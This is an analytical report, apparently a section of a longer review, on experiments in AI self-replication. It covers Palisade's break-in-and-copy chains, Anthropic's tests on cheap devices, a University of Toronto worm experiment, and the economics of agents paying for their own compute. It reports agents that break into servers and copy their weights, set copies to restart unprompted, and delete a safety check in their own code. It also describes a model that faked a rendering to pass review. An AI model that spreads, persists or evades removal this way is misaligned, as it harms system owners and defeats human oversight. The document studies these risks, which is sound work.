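| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 | 81% of 36 | 72% of 40 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 | 0% of 47 | 0% of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 | 33% of 36 | 15% of 82 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 | 19% of 47 | 7% of 124 |
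| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 | 33% of 48 | 27% of 59 |

Some of these rates are imprecise. Nine successes in 47 runs, for example, are consistent with a true rate from about 10% to 33%. But the rise from 6% to 81% between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, released nine months apart, is far too large to be due to chance.

Counting refusals as failures changes the models' ranking as well as their success rates. Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 both succeeded in 33% of runs when refusals are excluded, but GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, so Qwen3.6-27B's success rate over all runs is almost twice as high. Air and colleagues emphasize the rates without refusals, which are the better measure of ability. Which rate matters for a population of copies depends on how the population starts. People who launch one deliberately can choose a model and instructions that rarely lead to refusals, or remove the safety training from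 an open-weight model. If an agent began copying on its own, a refusal by one of its copies would be a failed attempt, though it would take little time. Refusal rates also varied widely between sets of runs. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 62% of runs against the first server, none of 114 against a second, and 78% of 421 in a third set.

### Where the attempts failed

The researchers tracked eight milestones in each run. Four cover the break-in, ending with full control of the server. The other four are finding the model's files, moving them, starting the model and getting an answer from it. The table covers four of the eight milestones and shows how many runs reached each, excluding refusals.

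| Model | Runs | Gained control | Moved the weights | Started the model | Got an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 26 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 34 | 29 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 | 16 |

Opus 4 already broke into the server every time, so its successors improved only at the steps that follow, which resemble ordinary system administration: moving very large files, installing software and getting a model to run. The break-ins always succeeded mostly because the server was easy to enter, but the setup work would be much the same on a more secure server.

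Qwen3.5-122B lost the most runs at the handoff between two agents. Each open-weight model ran as two agents, the first to break in and the second to do the copying, because a single agent tended to run out of context (the amount of text it can take into account at once). In 15 of the 30 runs in which Qwen3.5-122B gained control, the first agent never started the second. If the handoff had always worked and the later steps had succeeded at the same rate, the model's success rate would have doubled to 38%.

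Air and colleagues attribute most failures after the handoff to agents running out of context or file transfers timing out, not to a lack of skill. Better supporting software could fix these problems, so per-attempt reliability might rise sharply without a better model. They cite Pan and colleagues (2025), who found that simple software enabled an older Qwen model with 32 billion parameters to copy itself in 70% of trials when it already had access to the target.

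### Copies that make copies

A population needs copies that can make further copies. To test this, the Palisade researchers saved the state of a server after a successful run and launched an attack from it on a second server with a different flaw. They then repeated this for a third hop. Without refusals, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of runs at the first hop, 9% at the second (10 of 114) and 6% at the third (6 of 94).

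The agents gained control more often at later hops, in 64% of runs at the first hop and about 95% at the next two. But the share of runs in which they gained control and then produced a working copy fell, from 30% of those in which they gained control at the first hop to 9% at the second and 7% at the third. Part of this decline may come from a stricter final milestone, since in chain runs the agent also had to launch the next attack. Later agents also started on machines that an earlier agent had set up in its own way, which may have made the files harder to find and move.

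This decline matters because every member of a population except its founders is a copy. If copies succeed 6% of the time, that success rate will soon determine how fast the population grows, however capable the first agent was. Three hops are too few to show whether the success rate would keep falling.

If a line of copies gets one try at each of the three hops, its chance of completing all three is 0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06, or about 0.1%. With up to ten independent tries at each, its chances of getting past the first, second and third hops rise to about 88%, 60% and 48%, and its chance of completing all three rises to about 25%.

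| Success rate per try at the three hops | One try per hop | Ten tries per hop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B without refusals: 19%, 9%, 6% | 0.1% | 25% |
| Qwen3.5-122B in all runs: 7%, 9%, 1.4% | 0.01% | 4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, if its first-hop rate held: 33% each | 4% | 95% |

It is more reasonable to assume that attempts are independent here than it was for Cuadron and Gupta's coding agents, which kept failing on the same chains of requests. Palisade measured these rates by running the same model repeatedly against the same one or two servers at each hop, so they describe repeated tries at a fixed target. But Palisade varied the wording of the prompt, while real copies might all inherit one that works badly. It also gave every run a fresh server, whereas outside the laboratory the first failed attempt might alert the owner and spoil the other nine.

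The low chance of completing a particular chain also understates how well the copies can spread, because a population doesn't depend on any one line. At 6% per attempt, a population holds its size if each unit makes about 16 attempts before it is lost. Air and colleagues report that a successful replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, so 16 attempts would take at most about 16 hours. They also cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. A unit that lasted ten days and made one attempt per hour would create about 15 more. On servers like Palisade's, then, even the lowest rate that Qwen3.5-122B achieved without refusals is far above the growth threshold.

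The researchers also ran one chain without saved states or resets. They rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on the first. The model broke into the second machine, installed itself there and launched the copy. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the next copy did the same to the fourth. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each, and the researchers then stopped the experiment. The run shows that a chain can proceed with no human involved, but a single success is little evidence of how often one would.

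### What easy targets leave out

Palisade's servers were much easier targets than most real ones. Each had one simple flaw and no firewall, intrusion detection or other defenses, and a break-in would expose the login details. The researchers told the agents which server to attack and made sure it could run the model. Qwen3.5-122B needed two high-end graphics processors and about 119 gigabytes of disk space. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would probably be finding servers that are both vulnerable and powerful enough, but they did not test that step.

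The growth model gives a rough estimate of how common such servers would have to be. A unit that makes 240 attempts in ten days must succeed once to replace itself. If it succeeds 6% of the time on suitable servers and never on others, about one in 15 of the servers it tries must be suitable. If it could rule out unsuitable servers in a minute or two instead of an hour, a much smaller share would be enough. An agent's ability to choose targets could therefore matter as much as its ability to take them over.

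Opus 4.6's 81% success rate would not apply to a population descended from it, because the copies it made ran Qwen3.5-122B and would succeed at Qwen's rate. Air and colleagues use the 81% figure to estimate what open-weight models might achieve as they approach the abilities of the leading proprietary ones.

Outside experts mostly accepted the results but doubted that they would apply outside the test environments. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, who told The Guardian that those environments were "like soft jelly in many cases" and that the outcome might look far less frightening on a company network with even moderate monitoring. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence calls the experiment a series of fairly standard intrusion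 tasks, and expects criminals who use agents to be a more immediate problem than agents acting alone. Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School calls the system "a worm with a planner attached" but considers the speed of improvement new.

The experts' main practical objection is that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network would attract attention. Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine where people work with AI models. This is a fair point, since companies that own suitable processors are the most likely to move large models. But the ten-day median time to discovery covers intrusions in general. An intruder that occupies an expensive processor competes with the owner's work and may be discovered much sooner. If discovery took less than about 16 hours on average, a population with a 6% success rate and hourly attempts would shrink even if every server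 were as easy to break into as Palisade's.

### Smaller models on cheaper devices

Few machines on the internet have the processors that Palisade's models needed. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) examines whether a replicator could instead run on cheap connected devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. Closing a data center would not stop such a population, and it would have far more possible hosts.

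The Anthropic researchers first tested separate parts of the process. A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. This is an advantage over ordinary worms, whose programmers must write code for each kind of device in advance.

The researchers also ran a much larger model than any one cheap device could hold. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android television boxes that cost about $55 each. The model worked, but at only 0.39 tokens (pieces of words) per second, according to *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), an entry in The Dispute Index, a website that tracks public disagreements. At that speed, an attempt that required an agent to write 50,000 tokens would take about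 a day and a half.

If a model has to be split across 15 boxes to run, capturing one box adds only a fifteenth of a working unit, so the growth threshold per capture is 15 times as high. The unit is also more fragile, because losing any one box stops the model unless the agent can replace the missing piece. If each box has a 2% chance of dropping out on a given day, the chance that at least one of the 15 does so is 26%.

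A model that fits on one device avoids these problems but makes more mistakes. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, tried a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters on a small home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. The model wrote about 13 tokens per second and passed six of eight checks. But when Saxton asked for a light that was not on its list of permitted devices, the model produced a command to switch that light on instead of refusing. The version with 4 billion parameters would not fit alongside the computer's normal work. This was one evening's test with six prompts and did not involve copying, but it illustrates the choice between a fast model that is often wrong and a better one that needs more hardware.

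### Joining the steps

To test the whole process, the Anthropic researchers set up eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, on a network isolated from the internet. They started an agent on one machine and told it to find the others, copy itself to them and get a model running on each. Of the open-weight models tested, only GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Zhou and Freeman say that stronger models can also complete the process, and these must have been proprietary.

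Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them. Kinniment and colleagues found the same pattern in 2023, though much smaller models now do the individual steps.

Nolan reports that when small models left notes for their successors, success at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. Palisade's success rates fell from one hop to the next, so the two studies disagree on whether reliability declines as copies make copies. The results may differ because copies in Nolan's study inherited advice about the task, while those in Palisade's inherited a machine that another agent had configured.

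If notes work outside the laboratory, the growth model's assumption of a constant q is too pessimistic. Suppose an attempt consists of four steps, each as hard as this setup task. Raising the success rate per step from 45% to 84% would raise the success rate of the whole attempt from 4% to 50%. A population that began below its growth threshold could then rise above it if it survived the first few generations and the notes reached enough of its members. However, 84% is the best result, not the average, and notes could also spread errors.

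GLM-5.2 succeeded in four of five trials, but its per-attempt reliability was not necessarily 80%, because each success required the agent to reach seven new machines. To complete four-fifths of trials, it would need to succeed about 97% of the time if it had only one try at each machine, or about 50% of the time if it had five independent tries at each. With only five trials, the true completion rate could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 96%.

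More importantly, the test did not add seven units in the sense that the growth model requires. The imitation devices were too small to run GLM-5.2, so it directed the copying from a separate server, and the devices received a different working model. By Crawley and Tanaka's rule, the server and the devices it directed might count as a single unit. Switching off the server would have removed the only open-weight model that had completed the whole process.

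### Doubling time and lifetime

Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on household devices to spread slowly, taking days to double. Whether it could sustain itself at that pace depends on how long its copies last.

Take a doubling time of three days, and suppose it describes additions alone, before any losses. If each unit adds *b* others per day, the population grows in proportion to e^(*bt*) and doubles when *bt* equals ln 2, or 0.693. A three-day doubling time therefore means that *b* is 0.231, or one addition per unit every 4.3 days. If units last *L* days on average, the fraction lost per day is 1/*L*. The population grows only if additions exceed losses:

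*L* > 3 / ln 2 ≈ 4.3 days.

The required lifetime is more than three days because new units also make copies, so the population doubles before the average unit has made one. It is always about 1.44 times the doubling time, or about ten days for a population that doubles every week.

| Average lifetime of a unit | What happens to the population |
|---|---|
| 3 days | halves every 6.8 days |
| 4.3 days | holds its size |
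| 5 days | doubles every 22 days |
| 14 days | doubles every 4.3 days |
| no losses | doubles every 3 days |

If the estimated doubling time already allows for losses, the condition is met by assumption, but it is still unclear whether units would last that long.

A population of agents can double every three days even if most copying attempts fail. Each unit needs to succeed about once every 4.3 days. If an attempt takes four hours, a unit can make 26 in that time, so about 4% must succeed. If an attempt takes a day and a half, as it might at the speed of the 15 television boxes, a unit can make about three, so roughly one in three must succeed.

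A lifetime of 4.3 days may be easy to reach on devices that nobody watches. Conficker infections took about 18 months to fall by half, and the owner of a television box is unlikely to notice a strange program unless the box stops working. But a model that uses most of the box's memory might well stop it from working. Restarting a device also removed Mirai, and could remove an agent that failed to make itself permanent. If a unit needs 15 boxes and stops when any one drops out, each box would have to last about 65 days on average for the unit to last 4.3 days.

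Slow growth would also give defenders time. Code Red spread around the world within a day, whereas a population that doubles every three days would take about 60 days to grow from one unit to a million. But most of Code Red's victims did not use the time they had, and many cheap devices never receive security updates.

### The dispute over Anthropic's warning

Zhou and Freeman's conclusion that small models may be "months away" from being able to replicate on household devices drew criticism within a day. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that Anthropic's testing software had started the agents, that the researchers had told them to spread, and that the target machines had been left accessible without a password. In a post that Nolan quotes, Kurtzer wrote that the experiment was "engineered to succeed" and still did not support its headline. According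 to the Dispute Index, the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and The Register's Brandon Vigliarolo raised similar objections, while Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, took Zhou and Freeman's post as a reminder to watch for thresholds in what models can do.

Zhou and Freeman concede much of this in the post. They describe their results as an upper bound on real-world success because the devices required no login, and they disclose that the directing model ran elsewhere. They also write, in a passage Saxton quotes, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) likewise reported that the tests were simplified and left out some security steps. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether the experiments justify a warning with a timescale of months, and less about what happened in them.

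Kurtzer's objection that the researchers told the agents to spread doesn't affect the estimate of how often an agent succeeds when it tries, and a criminal could give the same instruction. The missing password matters more, because it removed the step that limited Code Red and that stopped Qwen3.6-27B in 20 of its 48 runs against Palisade's easy server. Kurtzer's claim that the experiment showed no self-replication is largely right, because GLM-5.2 did not copy itself. Palisade's Qwen models did, but only onto powerful servers. Neither study showed a model breaking into a household device, installing its own weights on it and repeating the process from there.

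The warning about timing rests on a projection. Zhou and Freeman tracked how quickly small models had improved and made what they call a rough estimate that, at the same pace, one would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. That deadline had not yet passed in early December, but researchers could easily check the projection by repeating the eight-machine trial with the newest models of 30 billion parameters or fewer. If one succeeded, a large directing model would no longer be needed, though even a model with 26 billion parameters had to run across 15 television boxes. To show that such a population could sustain itself, researchers would also have to run the directing model on the devices, restore the login and measure how long the copies last.

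## An AI-driven worm on a test network of 33 machines

In Palisade's chains, only one agent worked at a time. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) let many copies work and spread at once. They released one agent into an isolated network of 33 machines, left it and its copies to work for seven days without human help, and repeated the experiment 15 times. Only about a third of attempts produced a working copy, but the average run ended with copies on 20.4 machines. The researchers, most of them at the University of Toronto, conclude that a population can be resilient even though its members are fragile. Their results support the claim that a population can withstand failed attempts to copy, but are much weaker evidence that it can withstand losing existing copies, because nobody was defending the network.

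### The network and the agents

The test network imitated a company's. It had 20 Linux servers and workstations, five Linux machines that stood in for computers with a graphics processor (GPU), four Windows machines, and four simple devices such as a printer and a camera. Each machine had at least one kind of weakness common in real companies, and all the machines could reach each other. The first agent started without information about the network's layout or weaknesses.

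The agents ran on an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Guan and colleagues withheld the model's name and much of their method. Models of this size often lose track of what they have found or repeat approaches that have already failed. The researchers therefore built supporting software that kept notes, divided each attempt into phases and made an agent give up on a machine after too many failures. Copies shared what they learned and reserved their targets so that no two attacked the same machine at once. Because agents sometimes rewrote their own code, the researchers inspected the machines directly as well as checking the agents' logs.

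### How often an attempt succeeded

The paper gives three success rates: 82% for finding a machine's weakness, 44% for gaining full control, and 88% for starting a copy. The counts in a diagram by Guan and colleagues show that the 44% is a share of the attempts that had already found the weakness. The paper's text instead describes it as a share of all attempts, which would mean that 39% of attempts produced a copy.

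| Stage | Attempts | Share of previous stage | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started | 954 | | 100% |
| Found the weakness | 785 | 82% | 82% |
| Gained full control | 346 | 44% | 36% |
| Started a copy | 306 | 88% | 32% |

Attempts therefore succeeded 32% of the time. If attempts were independent and all machines equally hard, three attempts would produce at least one copy 69% of the time, not the 77% that the higher figure implies.

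The 306 copies across 15 runs average 20.4 machines per run, or 62% of the network. The longest line of copies in each run averaged 5.1 generations, and two runs reached seven. The worm took control of 12 machines in its worst run and 27 in its best, and the paper presents the best run as representative.

Palisade's agents often broke in but then failed to get a model running. In the worm test, breaking in was the harder part, partly because the supporting software did most of the installation. Without that software, the model kept making errors when it set up copies. The copies in the main runs also didn't have to carry or start their own model.

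### Retries and shared findings

Guan and colleagues argue that the population compensates for fragile copies in two ways. When one copy fails to capture a machine, another tries again with a fresh line of reasoning, and copies pass on discoveries that make later attempts easier.

The types of failure partly support the argument about retries. In about two-thirds of the attempts that found the weakness but failed to gain control, the agent chose a suitable approach but made a mistake in carrying it out, which a second try may well avoid. Failed attempts also seldom spoiled the target for later ones. The researchers attributed only three of 442 failures at this stage to a machine that no longer worked properly, probably because of an earlier attempt. The worm captured one server in only nine of 44 attempts, but those successes came in nine different runs, so it captured the server in more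 than half of the runs.

The evidence that copies benefit from sharing what they find is less direct. Guan and colleagues set up two machines so that agents would get in using a password stored elsewhere on the network. The worm took control of these machines in 20 of 30 opportunities, which required agents to use what they or other copies had found on other machines. But the researchers did not compare the worm with a version whose copies did not share discoveries, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

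The researchers mistakenly packaged the network's administrator passwords with the worm in one run, which they excluded from their results. An agent found the passwords and shared them, and the worm began to spread much faster. At 80 hours, the researchers tried to stop every copy but missed one. That copy still had the passwords, shared them with its new copies, and started a second wave of growth.

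### Easy machines and hard ones

The worm had taken over an average of 62% of the network after a week, and the results suggest that more retries could have captured the remaining machines. It needed about five days to reach half the network and was still spreading during the last two days. It also took control of each of the 33 machines in at least one run.

The machines differed greatly in difficulty. Attempts to gain full control succeeded all 15 times on the easiest machine and only once in 54 tries on the hardest. The table groups the machines by this success rate, leaving out one that the researchers had set up wrongly in ten of the runs.

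| Machines | Attempts | Successes | Success rate per attempt | Runs in which a given machine fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 easiest | 303 | 206 | 68% | 92% |
| 11 in the middle | 376 | 108 | 29% | 65% |
| 6 hardest | 310 | 19 | 6% | 21% |

The six hardest machines took up 31% of all attempts and produced 6% of the successes. (The counts for individual machines add up to slightly different totals from those in the diagram.)

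These differences limit what retries can achieve. The machines' individual success rates average 45%. If every machine had that rate, three tries at each would capture 27 of the 33. Applying the retry formula to each machine's own rate gives a lower number.

| Tries at each machine | Expected captures if all are equally hard | Expected captures at the measured rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
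| 3 | 27.4 | 23.4 |
| 10 | 32.9 | 29.2 |
| 30 | 33.0 | 31.6 |

The first few attempts capture most of the easy machines, so later attempts are mostly on machines where they will probably fail again. The estimates for the hardest machines are uncertain because two of them were captured only once each.

The worm also had little time for retries, averaging 3.4 tries per run at each of the six hardest machines. At a success rate of one in 54, it would need about 37 tries for an even chance of capturing the hardest machine, or around ten weeks at the pace of these runs. More copies might not shorten that time much, because only one copy at a time could work on a given machine. The retry argument is right about machines of middling difficulty, but a week was too short for retries to overcome the hardest ones.

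Hard targets matter less for sustaining a population than for capturing a whole network. Each unit has to replace itself once before it is lost, and it can do so on an easy machine. Without the six hardest machines, the rate of gaining control would have been 46% per attempt instead of 34%. A population with plenty of other targets could get much of this benefit by giving up on difficult ones early. In a closed network, the easy machines run out and the success rate falls, even if the agents are as capable as before. The per-attempt reliability in the growth model therefore depends on the supply of easy targets as well as on the agent.

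### A network without defenders

Guan and colleagues installed no antivirus software, intrusion detection or active firewall, and nobody defended the network. The loss rate was therefore close to zero, and so was the growth threshold. An agent that succeeded 1% of the time would also have spread, though much more slowly. The experiment shows that 32% reliability is enough for the population to grow when copies are almost never lost. It did not test how many losses the worm could have survived.

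The worm's speed allows a rough estimate of how long its copies needed to last. Suppose copies were running on half the network, or 16.5 machines, after five days and on 20.4 after seven, with steady growth in each period. Counting the first agent, the worm then averaged about nine copies over the first five days, and each added another about every three days. Over the last two days it averaged about 19 copies, and each added another only about every ten days. By the end, copies would have had to last about ten days on average to replace themselves.

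The median time to detect an intrusion, as cited by Air and colleagues, is also ten days, so ordinary defenses might have been enough to stop the worm's growth at that point. On a larger network with more easy machines, copies could have kept spreading at the earlier pace, and the population could have survived even if each copy lasted a much shorter time. But a company that discovers one copy will probably search its other machines and could remove many copies at once.

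Removing a copy also has little lasting effect if the weakness remains, because the cleaned machine becomes a target again, and many of the captured machines were easy to capture. The worm's design allows copies to recapture cleaned machines, though the 15 main runs did not test this. The second wave in the excluded run shows that a single survivor can rebuild a population, but that survivor already had passwords for the whole network. Changing the passwords would have removed its main advantage.

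Agents also took steps that could make losses rarer. In two runs, an agent set its copy to restart if somebody stopped it, although nobody had told it to. Several times, a faulty safety check in the worm's own code kept copies from starting, and the agents that had made them found the check and deleted it, which WannaCry's copies could not do. A population that can repair its own code may be harder to stop through a shared flaw, provided some members are still running when the flaw takes effect.

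Patching may also become a weaker defense. Guan and colleagues gave three machines flaws that became public after the model was trained, and the agents gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts, or 61%. The agents had access to published information about these flaws, so the test shows that they could apply new instructions, but not that they could discover flaws themselves. That ability could still let the worm keep spreading after a patch closed one of its routes.

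Defenders would still have several ways to slow the worm. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that isolating machines, canceling stolen passwords and patching all still break its paths. The paper describes the experiment as stronger evidence that agents can adapt than that they can operate unnoticed. The worm's developers deliberately didn't teach it to hide, and it left consistent traces that monitoring software could look for. They call their test network a worst case because no internal barriers separated the machines.

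The network also had no secure machines, so the 32% does not include the attempts that agents would waste on secure machines in other networks. The experiment did not measure how quickly an agent could recognize a secure machine and move on.

### Where the computing power came from

The worm is supposed to run its model on the machines it captures, but in the main runs the model ran on a shared pool of GPUs outside the test network, because the researchers had 30 GPUs for 15 simultaneous experiments. The pool allowed each run to make about ten requests to the model at once.

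New copies had to share a fixed supply of computing power, which may help explain why their number grew roughly linearly at first instead of exponentially. The worm also tended to compromise the easiest machines first, so each copy's chance of spreading declined as the number of copies rose.

The pool also gave the worm a single point of failure, which its design is meant to avoid. Each copy sent its requests to the copy that had created it, and they passed up the line to the first machine and then to the pool. Switching off the first machine would have cut every copy off from the model, and losing a machine partway up a line would have cut off all the copies below it. If each machine had a 2% chance of dropping out on a given day, a fifth-generation copy, which depended on its own machine and five others, would have had an 11% chance of being disabled that day. The worm's software can redirect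 requests to other captured GPUs, but none were available in the main runs.

Guan and colleagues tested separately whether an agent could set up the model on a captured machine. They gave the agent full control of the five GPU machines, this time with real GPUs attached. It started both the model and a copy that could use it in 22 of 32 attempts, or 68.8%. When the copy could rely on a model running elsewhere, the rate was 93.8%. They attribute most of the difference to configuring the model and connecting other copies to it, and expect better supporting software to close much of the gap.

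Combining the two experiments gives a population smaller than 20.4. The worm took control of an average of 3.7 GPU machines per run. If it had set up the model on 68.8% of them, about 2.6 could have run it. By Crawley and Tanaka's definition, a unit needs its own model and computing power, so the average run might have added two or three units. The other copies would have depended on those units to run the model, so defenders who found those few machines could have disabled the rest.

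The pool of 30 GPUs served 15 runs, or about two GPUs per run, so a worm that relied on two or three captured GPUs might have reached a similar pace by the end of the week. But it would probably have started more slowly, and the researchers acknowledge that their spreading times may be optimistic for a worm that begins with one GPU.

The pool also gives a rough estimate of the computing power each copy required. Thirty GPUs running for a week provide 5,040 GPU-hours, or about five per attempt and 16 per working copy. At the $2 per GPU-hour assumed in the earlier comparison with Code Red, each working copy would have cost about $33. Guan and colleagues put the attacker's cost per additional infection at zero because the attacker doesn't pay for the GPUs a worm captures. A population that rented its computing power would have to pay about $33 for each new copy, plus the cost of keeping existing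 copies running.

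## Agents that must earn the money they run on

The worm in Guan and colleagues' experiment ran on computing power that it didn't pay for. A population that rents its computers must earn the rent, and every failed job uses up some of its money. Qu and colleagues call agents that can support themselves this way "self-sovereign". They argue in their April 2026 paper that such agents are a near-term possibility, though they acknowledge no full example exists yet.

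### Covering costs and replacing copies

By Qu and colleagues' definition, an agent funds itself when its expected income over some period is at least as large as its operating costs:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry.

R is income. The costs include running the model, using outside tools, renting servers and storage, paying transaction fees, and redoing or abandoning failed work. An agent whose income covers these costs is still easy to stop if it depends on one host, because the hosting company can close the agent's account however much money it has. To last, a population of agents must also replace the copies it loses.

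New copies cost money, so the two conditions are linked. Suppose running a copy costs *k* dollars a day, a fraction *d* of the copies drop out each day, and each replacement costs *C* dollars. To hold its size, the population must earn an average of *k* + *dC* dollars per copy per day. Qu and colleagues cite a reported running cost of about $1 an hour, or $24 a day, for the inexpensive model MiniMax M2.5. With losses of 10% a day and the $33 per new copy estimated for the worm, each copy would have to earn an average of $27.30 a day. If each new copy also needed another $500 to open accounts and survive its first failures, that would rise to $77.30.

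### The break-even reliability of a paid job

Suppose a job pays *v* if the client accepts the work, each try costs *c*, and a failure costs a further *L* in refunds or damage to the agent's account. An agent that succeeds with probability *q* expects to make

*qv* − (1 − *q*)*L* − *c*

per job. Setting this to zero gives the break-even reliability:

*q* = (*c* + *L*)/(*v* + *L*).

An agent that spends $2 on each attempt at a $100 job breaks even at a 2% success rate if failure costs nothing more, and at about 35% if each failure costs a further $50.

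| Further cost of each failure | Break-even rate at $2 per try | Break-even rate at $20 per try |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 2% | 20% |
| $10 | 11% | 27% |
| $50 | 35% | 47% |
| $100 | 51% | 60% |
| $500 | 84% | 87% |

Cheaper computing makes a large difference only when failures cost little. Cutting the computing cost of an attempt from $20 to $2 lowers the break-even success rate tenfold if failures cost nothing beyond the computing, but only from 87% to 84% if each failure costs another $500. Even with free computing, an agent would need to succeed a third of the time to break even if each failure cost $50.

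Spending more on each try can also produce worse results. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged $6.72 per task on a coding benchmark at its high-effort setting. At maximum effort it averaged $44.70 and scored lower than at a cheaper setting. If a job pays $100 and failure carries no penalty, an agent with these costs must succeed about 7% of the time to break even at high effort and about 45% at maximum effort.

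The penalty *L* is the clearest difference between earning and copying. A failed Code Red probe left the worm just as able to send the next one. An agent that fails a job loses the money it spent, and a bad review can make other clients less willing to hire it. The platform may also suspend its account, a risk that Qu and colleagues say deployed agents already face. If a failed job has a 5% chance of closing an account that would have earned $1,000 in future profits, that risk alone adds $50 to *L*.

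An agent would lose much less from each failure in some kinds of illegal work. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent seeking steady revenue might drift toward spam or phishing. Like a worm's probes, each message costs almost nothing to send, and most failures are just messages that people ignore. A population living on fraud might therefore survive with a very low success rate until email providers or payment companies closed its accounts.

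### Success rates on real freelance projects

The best evidence on how often agents can do paid work comes from the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of 240 projects that professionals on the freelance platform Upwork had completed. The projects include architectural plans, animations, data analysis and web apps. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the mean cost was $633. Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's. The agent succeeds if most of them think its work meets the brief at least as well as the professional's, so that a reasonable client would accept it.

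When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. About a year later the top score was 41.3%. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) takes this figure from comparisons that Anthropic published when it released Fable 5.2.

| Agent | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|
| Best agent at launch (October 2025) | 2.5% |
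| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 41.3% |

Better models may account for only part of this rise, because the agents also got larger budgets and better software. At launch, they could spend up to $30 per project. When the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported the Fable 5 result, the limit was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5. The testers had also added a second agent that reviewed each piece of work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision.

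The benchmark does not measure profit. One of its metrics adds up the value of the projects an agent completes, and another estimates how much a client would save, but neither subtracts what the agent spent on its failures. The break-even formula gives a rough estimate of profit. Suppose Fable 5.2 spent $150 per project, the limit for Fable 5, and was equally likely to succeed on cheap and expensive projects. At the mean price of $633, it would take in an average of $261 per project and make $111, so it could afford a penalty of up to about $190 per failure. At the median price of $200, it would lose $67 per project even without a penalty. If it spent $50 per project instead, it would make about $33 at the median price, and a penalty of more than $56 per failure would turn that into a loss.

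An agent could therefore earn much more by choosing well-paid projects, if it could complete them. The Center for AI Safety found that agents succeeded as often on projects that took professionals longer, and perhaps slightly more often. In coding, by contrast, longer tasks are usually harder for agents. Agents could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished some jobs in minutes that take a person hours. Multiplying the success rates of individual steps is therefore a poor way to predict which freelance jobs an agent can do, and long jobs that pay well may be no riskier than short ones.

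Nobody helped the agents while they worked, but people had already done much of what a freelancer must do to earn a living. They had found the projects, gathered the files, and set up a computer with more than 30 professional applications. They had also left out any project that required contact with the client. An agent on its own would have to win the work, ask about unclear instructions, handle complaints, and collect payment. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) similarly argues that the tasks are so well defined and self-contained that high scores would not imply that agents could automate digital professions end to end.

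Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organization, and none met its standard for an employee. The Remote Labor Index may, however, underestimate what agents could sell, since a client who pays a tenth of a professional's fee may accept worse work. Its scores also lack confidence intervals, so it is hard to tell from them how much an agent's income would vary from month to month.

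### Withholding bad work

An agent could avoid many penalties, and become profitable without getting better at its work, by delivering only what it expects a client to accept. Suppose it succeeds on 10% of $100 jobs, spends $2 on each job, and pays a $50 penalty whenever it delivers a failure. If it delivers everything, it loses an average of $37 per job. If it can recognize and withhold nine-tenths of its failures at no extra cost, it makes an average of $3.50 per job.

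Some failures are easy to catch. In an analysis of early agents on the Remote Labor Index, Scale Labs found corrupt, empty or wrongly formatted files in about 18% of failed projects and missing or incomplete work in 36%. But the most common problem, at 46%, was amateurish quality, which an agent may not notice.

The Center for AI Safety tested how well an AI judge could replace human evaluators. The judge overestimated the newer models, accepting 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when human evaluators accepted 6.3%. In one case GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a rendering of a bathroom, and detecting this required opening the underlying 3D model.

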